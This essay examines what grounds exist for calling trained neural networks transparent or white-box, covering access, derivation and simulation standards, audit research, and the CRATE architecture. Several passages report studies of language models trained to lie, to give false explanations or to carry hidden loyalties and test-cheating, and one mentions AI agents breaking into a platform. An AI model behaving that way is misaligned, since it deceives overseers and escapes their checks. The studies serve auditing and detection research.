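# What Justifies Calling a Trained Neural Network Transparent or White-Box

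## What the words "transparent" and "white-box" claim about a network

In machine learning, a transparent model is one whose workings people can know or understand. Researchers often call such a model a white box, and call a model that lacks transparency opaque or a black box. They apply these words to artificial neural networks, the kind of model behind current image recognisers and chatbots, on very different grounds. Some call a network white-box because they can read every number stored in it, while others reserve the word for networks whose arithmetic a person could follow. A network can be transparent in either sense and opaque in the other.

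### What there is to know about a trained network

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns numbers, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. It computes these outputs using simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

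An optimisation procedure, not a programmer, sets a trained network's weights. The usual procedure, gradient descent, starts from small random weights, then repeatedly measures the network's error on examples with known answers and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook on deep learning, explains that the layers before the last one are called "hidden" because the training data show what the last layer should produce, but not what any of the others should do.

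A person can know four different things about a trained neural network. The first is the training procedure, which consists of the data, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights. The second is the architecture, meaning how many units the network has, how they connect and which function each applies. The designers normally fix this before training begins. The third is the learned weights, and the fourth is the computation on one input, meaning the activations produced when the network processes, for example, one photograph. The architecture and weights (including the biases) together determine the computation on every input, so anyone who has both can rerun it. Someone who has only the training procedure and the architecture knows less, because in practice nobody can predict the weights of a large network without training it.

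### A network small enough to work by hand

The exclusive-or function takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. No linear model can compute it. When the first input is 0 the output has to rise with the second input, and when the first input is 1 the output has to fall with it, but a linear model gives the second input a single fixed coefficient. The linear model with the lowest mean squared error on the four cases simply returns 0.5 for all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues solve the problem with one hidden layer of two ReLU units, h1 and h2, and a linear output y:

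h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network has six weights. The four leading into the hidden units all equal 1, and the two leading out of them are 1 and −2. The only nonzero bias is −1, in h2. The calculations for the four possible inputs are as follows.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
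| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The hidden layer maps both inputs whose correct answer is 1 to the same activations, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. A linear output layer can then compute the answer.

"Exclusive-or" describes what the network does only at these four points. The network also accepts other numbers, and because both hidden units depend only on the sum s = x1 + x2, a short formula gives its output for any input. The output is 0 when s is negative, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is greater than 1. Inputs of 2 and 1, for example, give −1, which is not a possible value of exclusive-or. Someone who has the formula therefore knows more about the network than someone who has seen only the four rows of the table.

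Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this network's weights by hand and then checked them, so it is not strictly a trained network. They note that gradient descent could arrive at the same values, since the error there is zero. But it would usually not find such clean integers, and the weights it reaches depend on where it starts. Doubling the weights and bias of h2 and changing its outgoing weight from −2 to −1, for example, leaves every output the same. The network is an easy case because it is tidier than a trained network of the same architecture would normally be, and many orders of magnitude smaller than the networks people argue about.

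### The term "white-box" before machine learning

The contrast between black and white boxes comes from the theory of systems and circuits. Both terms appear in the preface to the second edition (1961) of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), a founding work in the study of control and communication. Wiener used "black box" for a device that performs a definite operation on an input voltage, but whose structure the engineer may not know. A white box is a similar device in which the engineer has built in the relation between input and output according to "a definite structural plan". Wiener remarked that neither term had a very settled usage.

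Wiener wanted to use white boxes to analyse unknown circuits. His method sends the same random electrical noise into the black box and a set of white boxes, each of which computes one term of a mathematical series. Multiplying the black box's output by a white box's output and averaging over time gives the coefficient of that white box's term. With suitable feedback, the white boxes can adjust their own levels until the whole assembly does what the black box does, although its internal structure "may be vastly different".

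Wiener's method is close to training a neural network, in that data determine the strengths of known parts. Wiener still called the assembly a white box after it had adjusted itself. But his engineer had designed every part to compute a known term of a series, whereas the designers of a network choose the units and let training determine what each hidden unit computes. Whether a trained network is a white box by Wiener's definition depends on whether its architecture counts as the structural plan. The method also shows that a white box can match a black box in behaviour without revealing how the black box is built.

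In software engineering, "white-box" describes a way of testing programs. *White Box Testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a method that requires the tester to know a good deal about how the thing under test is built and how its code works. Williams (2006), in the teaching chapter *White-Box Testing*, explains how testers use this knowledge. They chart the decisions in the code, then add one to the number of decisions to get the number of independent paths through the program, each of which needs at least one test. Her example, the rules for landing on a property in Monopoly, has five decisions and so six paths. When a white-box test fails, the tester knows which lines ran and can look for the fault there. A failed black-box test shows only a symptom, and finding the cause can take a long time.

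Part of this carries over to networks. Each ReLU is either at zero or above it, which is a little like a branch in a program, and the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are enough to put both hidden units of the exclusive-or network through both states. Diagnosis carries over less easily. A tester can check a line of code against what its programmer intended it to do. Nobody intended anything in particular by a single weight in a trained network, so a tester who sees the wrong answer and every number behind it may still not know which number is at fault.

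Machine learning researchers kept the imagery but often used it to make a stronger claim. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found papers that equate interpretability with understanding how a model works, and that call understandable models transparent and incomprehensible ones black boxes. These papers require somebody to understand what is inside the box before it counts as white, whereas software testers only require the code to be open.

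### Disclosure is a different matter

In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) report that "transparency" in policy documents generally means making information available for scrutiny, including information about how developers built, trained and deployed a system. A company can meet that demand by releasing the information, even if no one can make sense of it. They also found no consensus on the vocabulary. They class explainability as a part of transparency, but cite other work that puts transparency under explainability.

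Disclosure matters for accountability, but it cannot settle whether a network is transparent in the sense researchers dispute. They disagree about what remains obscure even when nothing is hidden. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2019) also sets aside corporate and government secrecy and the confusion of untrained users, and deals only with the opacity that troubles skilled people who build and use the systems.

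### Lipton's three levels

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. He divides transparency into three levels.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters (the weights and biases, in a network) and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but says the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes two versions of the requirement, one about the total size of the model and one about the work needed for a single prediction. The two can differ greatly in a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions,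 because one case passes through only a few of its branches. On Lipton's view, a large enough tree can therefore be less transparent than a compact network.

Decomposability requires each part of a model, meaning every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This rules out models with obscure inputs. Lipton also warns against accepting such explanations without checking them. In a linear model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity, even though the weight's label is equally readable in both cases.

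Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning. A network can lack this kind of transparency and still be easy to simulate. A schoolchild can simulate the exclusive-or network in under a minute, but how gradient descent behaves on that architecture depends on its random starting weights.

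### Humphreys on opacity

The most frequently cited philosophical definition of opacity is older than the current debate and concerned computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on what the agent can know or justify by using the process. The process is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for people to examine and justify every step.

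Under this definition, a process may be opaque to one person and not to another, or to every human being and not to a machine. Opacity also depends on which elements of the process are relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs as part of the justification and another finds too trivial to count. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that people want different things from a process, and that in many cases no universal standard settles which elements are relevant. The six weights and the biases are all that someone needs to know to check the outputs of the exclusive-or network, but a person who wants to know why training would favour one set of weights over another needs more than the formula.

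Greif also distinguishes not knowing how a model operates from not knowing what it represents. A radiologist with unlimited patience could follow every multiplication in a network that reads X-rays and still not know which feature of a lung a given unit responds to.

### Creel's three forms

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what is known about a computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. In her example, cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment of telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt the data. Only run transparency would expose this fault, because neither the algorithm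 nor the code contains any trace of it.

Each form can occur without the others, and Creel uses this against earlier accounts. Humphreys had proposed that a process becomes transparent when someone can break it down into acceptable steps. Creel replies that anyone can trace the execution of any program, and that a trace of every line may still leave the reader unable to state the algorithm or say how much each step contributed. She also objects to Lipton's simulatability, because following one input through to its output shows little about the whole program. A very complex program might have one simple path, such as one that ends at once in an error message. She concedes that Lipton may have meant that a person must be able to follow every path. But nobody can follow infinitely many possible inputs one at a time, so a person needs a model of how the system treats its inputs. The formula in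 s is such a model for the exclusive-or network, but nobody has one as short for a large image classifier.

Applied to networks, Creel's division distinguishes at least two algorithms in a learning system, the one that does the learning and the one that is learned. The phrase "the algorithm" tends to obscure this distinction. Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns only the learning algorithm. Creel's functional transparency covers both, and within the same system the two can differ sharply in how transparent they are. She writes that someone with the weights and an input image could trace the responses of thousands of units and so predict the classification. People also know how the learning algorithm works. But they do not know how the learned algorithm brings about its result, so Creel concludes that deep networks lack functional transparency. She does not require all three forms of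 transparency for every purpose, since the form worth having depends on the task.

### Five standards

These distinctions make it possible to state the grounds on which researchers call a trained network transparent or white-box. There are five main ones:

- By the access standard, a network is white-box if people can read and change every weight and activation.
- By the derivation standard, a network is white-box if its layers follow mathematically from a stated objective.
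- By the component standard, which is Lipton's decomposability, a network is transparent if each of its parts has a meaning that a person can read.
- By the causal standard, a network is transparent if an account of its mechanism correctly predicts what happens when someone changes its internals.
- By the simulation standard, which is Lipton's simulatability, a network is transparent if a person can work out its output from its input in reasonable time.

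The exclusive-or network meets both the access and simulation standards. A network with billions of weights can also fully meet the access standard, but it fails the simulation standard because no person could work through its arithmetic in a lifetime. The question is which of the five standards is enough to justify calling a network "transparent" or "white-box".

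## The view that access to the weights is enough

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, calls neural networks white boxes because people have "full read-write access to their internals". Belrose is contrasting them with brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and nobody has a map of the connections or knows how strong each one is. Scanners pick up blood flow and electrical activity only coarsely, and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. But anyone who has a network's file can look up any weight, record any activation, change either and run the network again. Belrose and the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope repeated the claim later that year in a joint essay, *AI is easy to control*.

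The idea had already appeared in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), which proposed, on behalf of the inspection company TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz, a way of certifying machine learning products. Winter, Eder and colleagues write that models "are in fact white boxes", since developers can trace every operation down to the last bit and reproduce its result. This matters for certification, they argue, because an inspector would have to try every possible input to a real black box, as nothing would justify assuming that similar inputs give similar outputs. For example, an inspector who can only query the exclusive-or network on the four binary inputs cannot exclude an output of 1,000 at (0.5, 0.5). Reading the weights rules this out, because they show that the output never changes by more than the sum of the inputs does.

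Winter and colleagues deliberately leave interpretability out of their definition of a white box, and say that reproducibility does not imply it. They also accept that a network can perform too many operations for a person to understand the process as a whole. Limited in this way, the view concerns what people can do with a network, and it is true of any network whose weights they have.

### What gradients add

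People can read and change any computer file, so read-write access alone does not set networks apart from other software. Belrose also argues from gradients. The gradient of an outcome gives the rate at which the outcome changes when each weight changes slightly. On the input (1, 1), the exclusive-or network has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and returns 0. The gradient of its output is 2 for the weight leading out of h1 and 1 for the weight leading out of h2. It is 1 for each weight leading into h1 and −2 for each weight leading into h2. An engineer can therefore predict that raising the weight from x1 to h2 by 0.01 will lower this output by 0.02.

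The backpropagation algorithm computes all these numbers together, even for billions of weights, with about as much computation as running the network a few times. Nothing comparable exists for ordinary programs, where changing one bit may have no effect or may cause a crash, and there is usually no way to make a slight change.

Belrose also writes that everything inside a network is "transparent" to gradient descent. This makes sense on Humphreys's account, where opacity is relative to an agent, but the agent here is an algorithm that responds only to the error it has to reduce. The exclusive-or network makes no error on its four training cases, so the gradient of the error is zero for every weight. The network returns −1 for the inputs 2 and 1, but the gradient does not reflect this.

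### The compiled program

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, responding to Belrose, compared a trained network to a one-terabyte program compiled into the form a machine runs, without the names and comments its programmers wrote. A software engineer can look at every bit of such a program, step through its execution and use tools that partly reconstruct the source code, but Byrnes expected most engineers would still call it closer to a black box. A trained network seemed to him to be in the same position, with billions of unlabelled parameters and no documentation. He objected most to Belrose's statement that people can analyse networks with essentially no effort, when interpretability researchers spend months on a single project.

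Belrose answered that the compiled program is a white box in a minimal sense, but that differentiability is a large part of the argument. To change what the program does, an engineer would have to decompile it and analyse the code, and Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding what programs do. An engineer who has a network's trillion weights can simply train it further towards the desired behaviour.

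Byrnes replied that being easy to shape has little to do with being a white box. A black box can have knobs on the outside that change what it does. In a simple thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as it warms and flips a switch at a set temperature. If the dial is broken, that temperature cannot be adjusted, yet anyone can understand the device after half a minute's explanation. Byrnes was willing to call a network a black box with an extra output channel for gradients.

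Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related objection to the joint essay. He saw a huge gap between having the weights and understanding how the network works inside, and thought interpretability research was closing it slowly. Pope answered that Soares had misread the claim, which was that optimisation with access to a system's internals controls the system better than optimisation without it, even when the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works.

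If gradient descent works equally well for someone who doesn't know the mechanism, as Pope answers, its success is no evidence that anyone knows it. Belrose and Pope have shown that networks differ from brains and compiled programs in that engineers can easily push a network towards any behaviour they can measure, but they have not shown that networks are easy to analyse. The example of the compiled program shows that a skilled person can have complete access to a thing without knowing how it works. Complete access may still be called "white-box", since some fields use the term that way.

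Byrnes later came to much the same conclusion in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), where he lists two facts that he hopes everyone can accept. First, people can view all of a language model's weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which they cannot do even with a mouse brain. Second, if the model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it did not output "banana". Aeroplane designers or Linux programmers could usually answer such a question about their own work quickly. Decades is a guess, but the contrast would hold even if the answer took a year. Byrnes recommends dropping both "black box" and "white box" and stating the facts instead.

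### What access permits in an audit

Auditors use "white-box" in a sense that does not require anyone to understand the network. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as access to a system's weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples. Auditors with black-box access can only send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two, and "outside-the-box" access covers training data, code and documents.

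With white-box access, auditors can rerun the network exactly and record what happens inside it. They can use the gradient to adjust an image's pixels towards a wrong answer, which finds damaging inputs far more efficiently than unguided search. They can also fine-tune a model to see whether a capability its developers tried to remove comes back, as it often does after a small number of examples.

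Measuring the internals can also support conclusions that outputs cannot. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A finite set of conversations can reveal pandering but cannot rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt to that difference.

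Auditors don't always need to see the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors run whatever tests they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat access as a scale, on which stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, if cost is ignored. But an auditor could have a perfect copy of the system and still be no better able to explain how it works.

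Used this way, "white-box" describes an investigator's access to a model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines each level by what the investigator can obtain, and notes that the same party may have different access in different incidents. Definitions of white-box access differ. *AI Forensics* includes the training data, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) requires only the activations, weights and architecture. Outsiders may not get even the lowest level of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the only outside investigators could not query the main model involved. The model's developer had white-box access to it.

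### How much access has helped

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much access helps with auditing. They trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to carry out three audits, and varied the size of each probe, the amount of data it had and the number of the target's layers it had access to.

In the first audit, which estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups, seeing the internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More data cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This is expected, since the quantity is a difference between two averages of the outputs.

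In the second case, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, regardless of their size or training data, so the outputs alone did not contain the information the auditor needed. Probes did better when given more of the model's internals.

The third audit tested whether probes could detect lies told by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With full access and the most data, the score was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, probes given the hidden layers did slightly worse than probes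 given only word probabilities. A probe that had learned to detect lying in general should not have failed this way, and Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra access let the probes fit details of the training lies.

Queries alone can reveal most of what a small network does. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to describe two networks that predict how stroke patients will fare. The networks took 25 clinical variables and had at most two hidden layers. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions, written as formulas, accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs when it had the weights and 94.7% when it could only send queries. Two small networks are a narrow test, but the weights added almost nothing even though the language model could compute freely in both conditions.

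Larger models that conceal how they make decisions are harder to interpret. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules about ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, others to give a false explanation, and others to give none. An AI agent then saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict further decisions. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that used the internals. When the explanations were false or missing, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other ways of reading the internals gave no reliable benefit. This modest gain gives some support to Belrose's emphasis on gradients.

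Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the decisions already seen, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. The best achievable accuracy with W exceeds the best achievable accuracy without it by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W carries about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. A tool that carries no further information cannot help. But suppose that W is the complete set of weights. The best possible predictor could then run the network and be right every time. Full access therefore leaves no information about the model's behaviour missing, and the agents' difficulty was in getting it out in a form they could use.

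In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country, and had an AI agent investigate them. With ordinary chat the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% and needs no access to the internals. Tools that read or altered activations helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others. In one case the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. A tool pointed to features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might have made the connection. *How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise reports that tools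 using the internals helped an agent find a planted racial bias in clinical models, while one of them made a planted age bias harder to find.

### One label for every open model

Under the access standard, a network is a white box to anyone who can download its weights, and all such networks are equally white-box. A company that publishes its network's weights turns the network from a black box into a white box for everyone else, without changing the weights.

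The AuditBench models show that calling a model a white box doesn't tell us how easy it is to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 models, so all are white boxes to anyone who downloads them. Yet across the tools they tried, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the group that was easiest to audit and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups differed in how the researchers had trained them, not in access. Grades of access can't capture this difference either, because an auditor with full access to every model is already at the highest grade.

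This may not matter for Belrose's purpose, which was to compare networks with brains. A word that applies to every network and no brain is enough to distinguish the two, but it cannot be a reason for preferring one open network to another.

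## The view that a mathematical derivation is enough

All published networks are equally white-box by the access standard, but by the derivation standard, whether a network is white-box depends on how it was designed. Engineers usually choose a network's layers by trial and error and look for reasons afterwards. A research group led by Yi Ma, of the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Hong Kong, first expresses what a network should achieve as a formula to maximise, then derives layers that should raise the formula's value step by step. The group calls the resulting network a white box because each of its operations has a stated purpose.

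The group's main example is CRATE, an image classifier. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues introduced it in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) and called such networks "mathematically fully interpretable". CRATE resembles a transformer, the type of network behind current language models and many image recognisers. A transformer for images cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then alternate between two operations. Attention adds to each token a weighted sum of all the tokens, with the largest weights on those most relevant to it. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then processes each token separately. Yu and colleagues derive close variants of both operations from a single objective.

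### Layers as steps of an algorithm

Their method, unrolled optimisation, goes back to *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010) by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun. Sparse coding describes a signal x as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary D. If z lists how strongly each pattern is present, the task is to find the z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ · (the sum of the absolute values in z).

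The first part is the error in reconstructing the signal, and λ sets the price of using a pattern. A standard algorithm, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), starts from z = 0 and improves it repeatedly. When the strengths cannot be negative, one iteration is

new z = ReLU(z + η · Dᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ),

where η is the step size. This multiplies by matrices, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, which is also what a network layer does. Ten iterations of the algorithm can therefore be written as a network with ten layers.

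Suppose the dictionary has one pattern, with D = 1, x = 1 and λ = 0.2. The best z is 0.8. With η = 0.5, the first three layers return 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, while with η = 1 a single layer returns 0.8. Gregor and LeCun set the numbers in each layer by training the network to find sparse codes, which was also the purpose of the original algorithm. A few trained layers came as close to the answer as many iterations of that algorithm.

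Ma's group first applied the method to classification in ReduNet, a network that Chan, Yu and colleagues published in 2022. The group's textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), describes how a formula computes each layer's matrices from the training data, one layer after another, so that even the weights are derived. Yu and colleagues warn that networks of this kind may perform poorly on large real datasets. For CRATE they derive only the form of the layers and leave the matrices to ordinary training on labelled images, so the derivation covers a trained network's architecture but not its weights.

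### The objective

Yu and colleagues call their objective sparse rate reduction. Let Z be a matrix whose N columns are the tokens, each a list of d numbers. The network should maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where ‖Z‖₀ is the number of entries in Z that are not zero. The other two terms are coding rates. The first is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d / Nε²) · ZZᵀ).

R estimates how much information is needed to store the tokens with precision ε, assuming they all come from one bell-shaped distribution. The determinant (det) combines the spread of the tokens in every direction, so R is large when the tokens are spread out in many directions.

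Rᶜ uses K subspaces, which are flat, low-dimensional slices of the token space. Each subspace has a matrix Uₖ that lists its p directions. Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates of the tokens' projections onto each subspace, calculated with p in place of d. The objective therefore favours tokens that are varied as a whole but compact within each subspace, and that have few nonzero entries.

For example, suppose two tokens lie in a plane whose horizontal and vertical axes are the two subspaces, and ε = 1. If the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then R is 0.693 and Rᶜ is 0.405, so R − Rᶜ is 0.288, and two entries are nonzero. If both tokens are (0.71, 0.71), then Rᶜ is the same but R falls to 0.549, so R − Rᶜ is only 0.144, and all four entries are nonzero. The first arrangement scores better under the objective because it has a larger R − Rᶜ and fewer nonzero entries.

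### From the objective to a layer

Each layer of CRATE is supposed to improve the tokens in two stages. The first should lower Rᶜ by taking a gradient descent step on the tokens themselves. The exact gradient requires inverting a matrix for every subspace, which takes a lot of computation, so Yu and colleagues use the matrix version of the approximation 1/(1 + a) ≈ 1 − a. The approximate gradient has two terms. Descending along the first-order term shrinks every token. The second-order term contains the products of each token with every other token in the same subspace, which measure how similar the tokens are.

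Yu and colleagues then pass these similarities through softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Each token now receives a weighted sum of the tokens most like it, much as in a transformer's attention. An ordinary transformer learns separate matrices for deciding which tokens are relevant and for what they pass on, whereas in the derivation Uₖ does both jobs. If A(Z) stands for this attention operation and c for the step size times some constants, the derived step is

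Z′ = (1 − c) · Z + c · A(Z).

The second move should raise R(Z) while reducing the number of nonzero entries in Z. The gradient of R also requires a matrix inverse. Yu and colleagues avoid it by assuming a dictionary D that leaves R nearly unchanged. They then look for a sparse code of the tokens in that dictionary with one ISTA step, which replaces the multilayer perceptron. In an appendix, they acknowledge that their choice of sparse-coding problem is "not backed up by rigorous theoretical justification". They add a more rigorous derivation of a similar step, under the assumption that all the tokens have length one and are at right angles to each other.

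The layer that Yu and colleagues go on to define is

Z′ = Z + A(Z), followed by the ISTA step.

It no longer contains the factor 1 − c, which shrank the tokens.

### What the layers do on ImageNet

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and tested whether its layers worked as designed. They ran 1,000 images through the network, measuring Rᶜ after each attention step and the share of nonzero entries after each ISTA step. Both quantities usually fell from one layer to the next. The main exception was the last layer, where the share of nonzero entries rose. Yu and colleagues attributed this rise to the linear classifier that follows the layer. Networks of other sizes behaved similarly. Untrained networks lowered the two quantities much less, which suggested that training had found better subspaces and dictionaries.

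CRATE also classified images nearly as well as a standard vision transformer. A version with 22.8 million parameters correctly labeled 70.8% of ImageNet test images, compared with 72.4% for a vision transformer with 22.05 million.

These measurements provide more evidence than access to the weights alone. Yu and colleagues stated each layer's purpose before measuring it, so the results could have proved them wrong. But they measured Rᶜ after each layer's attention step, so an ISTA step comes between consecutive measurements, and each layer has its own learned subspaces. A fall in Rᶜ from one layer to the next therefore does not show that attention caused it.

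### The missing term

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, measured the coding rate Rᶜ immediately before and after each attention step, using the same subspaces both times. They stacked 12 attention steps without ISTA steps, gave them random subspaces and fed in random tokens. Rᶜ went up at every layer, which means the attention step expanded the tokens that Yu and colleagues had designed it to compress.

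Hu and colleagues trace the fault to the first-order term of the gradient, which the layer leaves out. The term matters even for a single token of one dimension. If all constants equal 1, the coding rate is R = ½ ln(1 + z²) and its gradient is z/(1 + z²). At z = 1 the rate is 0.347 and the gradient is 0.5. A descent step of size 0.1 moves z to 0.95 and lowers the rate to 0.322, as intended.

The approximation replaces the gradient with z − z³, where z is the first-order term and −z³ is the second-order term. Keeping only the second-order term makes the gradient at z = 1 appear to be −1. The step then increases z to 1.1, which raises the rate to 0.396.

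CRATE's attention step does the same in this example. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so A(z) = z, and adding 0.1 · A(z) to z also gives 1.1. The token grows because this step doesn't shrink z before adding the attention term. The derived step does, which gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and leaves the rate unchanged.

Restoring the first-order term might not make the step lower the coding rate. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several versions of the step. The exact gradient lowered the rate, but the approximation with both terms still raised it. This can also happen with the single number. At z = 0.5 the approximate gradient is 0.375, close to the true value of 0.4. At z = 1 its two terms cancel. At z = 2 it is −6 while the true gradient is 0.4, so a step of 0.1 raises z to 2.6 and the rate from 0.805 to 1.024. Buchanan and colleagues note in their textbook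 that the approximation works only for small tokens. They say the final architecture includes normalisation, which rescales the tokens and can keep them small enough in practice.

Hu and colleagues' experiment shows that the form of the step as built is not enough to make it compress. The experiment used neither trained weights nor ISTA steps, so it does not show that Rᶜ rises through a whole trained CRATE network. If the complete network compresses its tokens, another part may be responsible, such as the normalisation or the ReLU, which Hu and colleagues suspect.

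### The replaced matrix

The networks that Yu and colleagues trained also differ from the derivation in how they carry the results of attention back to the full space. In the derivation, the matrices Uₖ that project the tokens onto the subspaces also do this, but the code uses a separate trainable matrix. Yu and colleagues say they made this change to simplify the implementation, but when they restored the derived matrix, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.8% to 63.3%. Using the stricter version of the sparse-coding step instead reduced it to 68.6%.

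Hu and colleagues tried several output matrices on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They also reversed the sign of the attention term, so that the layer computes Z − A(Z) and should lower Rᶜ.

| Version of CRATE | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Derived output matrix | 3.94 | 76.87 |
| Fixed random output matrix | 3.94 | 80.73 |
| Derived output matrix, attention subtracted | 3.94 | 81.52 |
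| Identity matrix as output matrix | 3.94 | 83.18 |
| Derived output matrix, transposed | 3.94 | 85.49 |
| Separate trained output matrix (CRATE as used) | 5.71 | 86.67 |

The version closest to the published derivation performed worst. Subtracting attention serves the objective better and raised accuracy by almost five percentage points. Hu and colleagues take this gain as a sign that the objective matters. But swapping the rows and columns of the output matrix helped much more, and nobody had derived that change from the objective. Even a matrix of fixed random numbers performed better than the derived matrix.

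The derivation standard does not require accuracy, and a white-box network may be worth having even if it makes more mistakes. But the network that was derived is not the one that nearly matches a vision transformer's accuracy. The more accurate network has an output matrix that does not come from the objective. Hu and colleagues write that this matrix "contaminates the framework and sacrifices the mathematical interpretability".

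They still found some value in the objective. They trained 64 variants of CRATE and compared each one's sparse rate reduction with its generalisation gap, the difference between its loss on new images and on training images. At the smaller of two network widths, the rank correlation was 0.445, higher than for any of the 22 other measures they tried. Adding the objective to the training loss raised accuracy by 0.74 percentage points for the version with the derived matrix and by 0.12 for CRATE as used. Sparse rate reduction may therefore be useful to measure even in a network whose layers are not derived from it.

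### What training does to the objective

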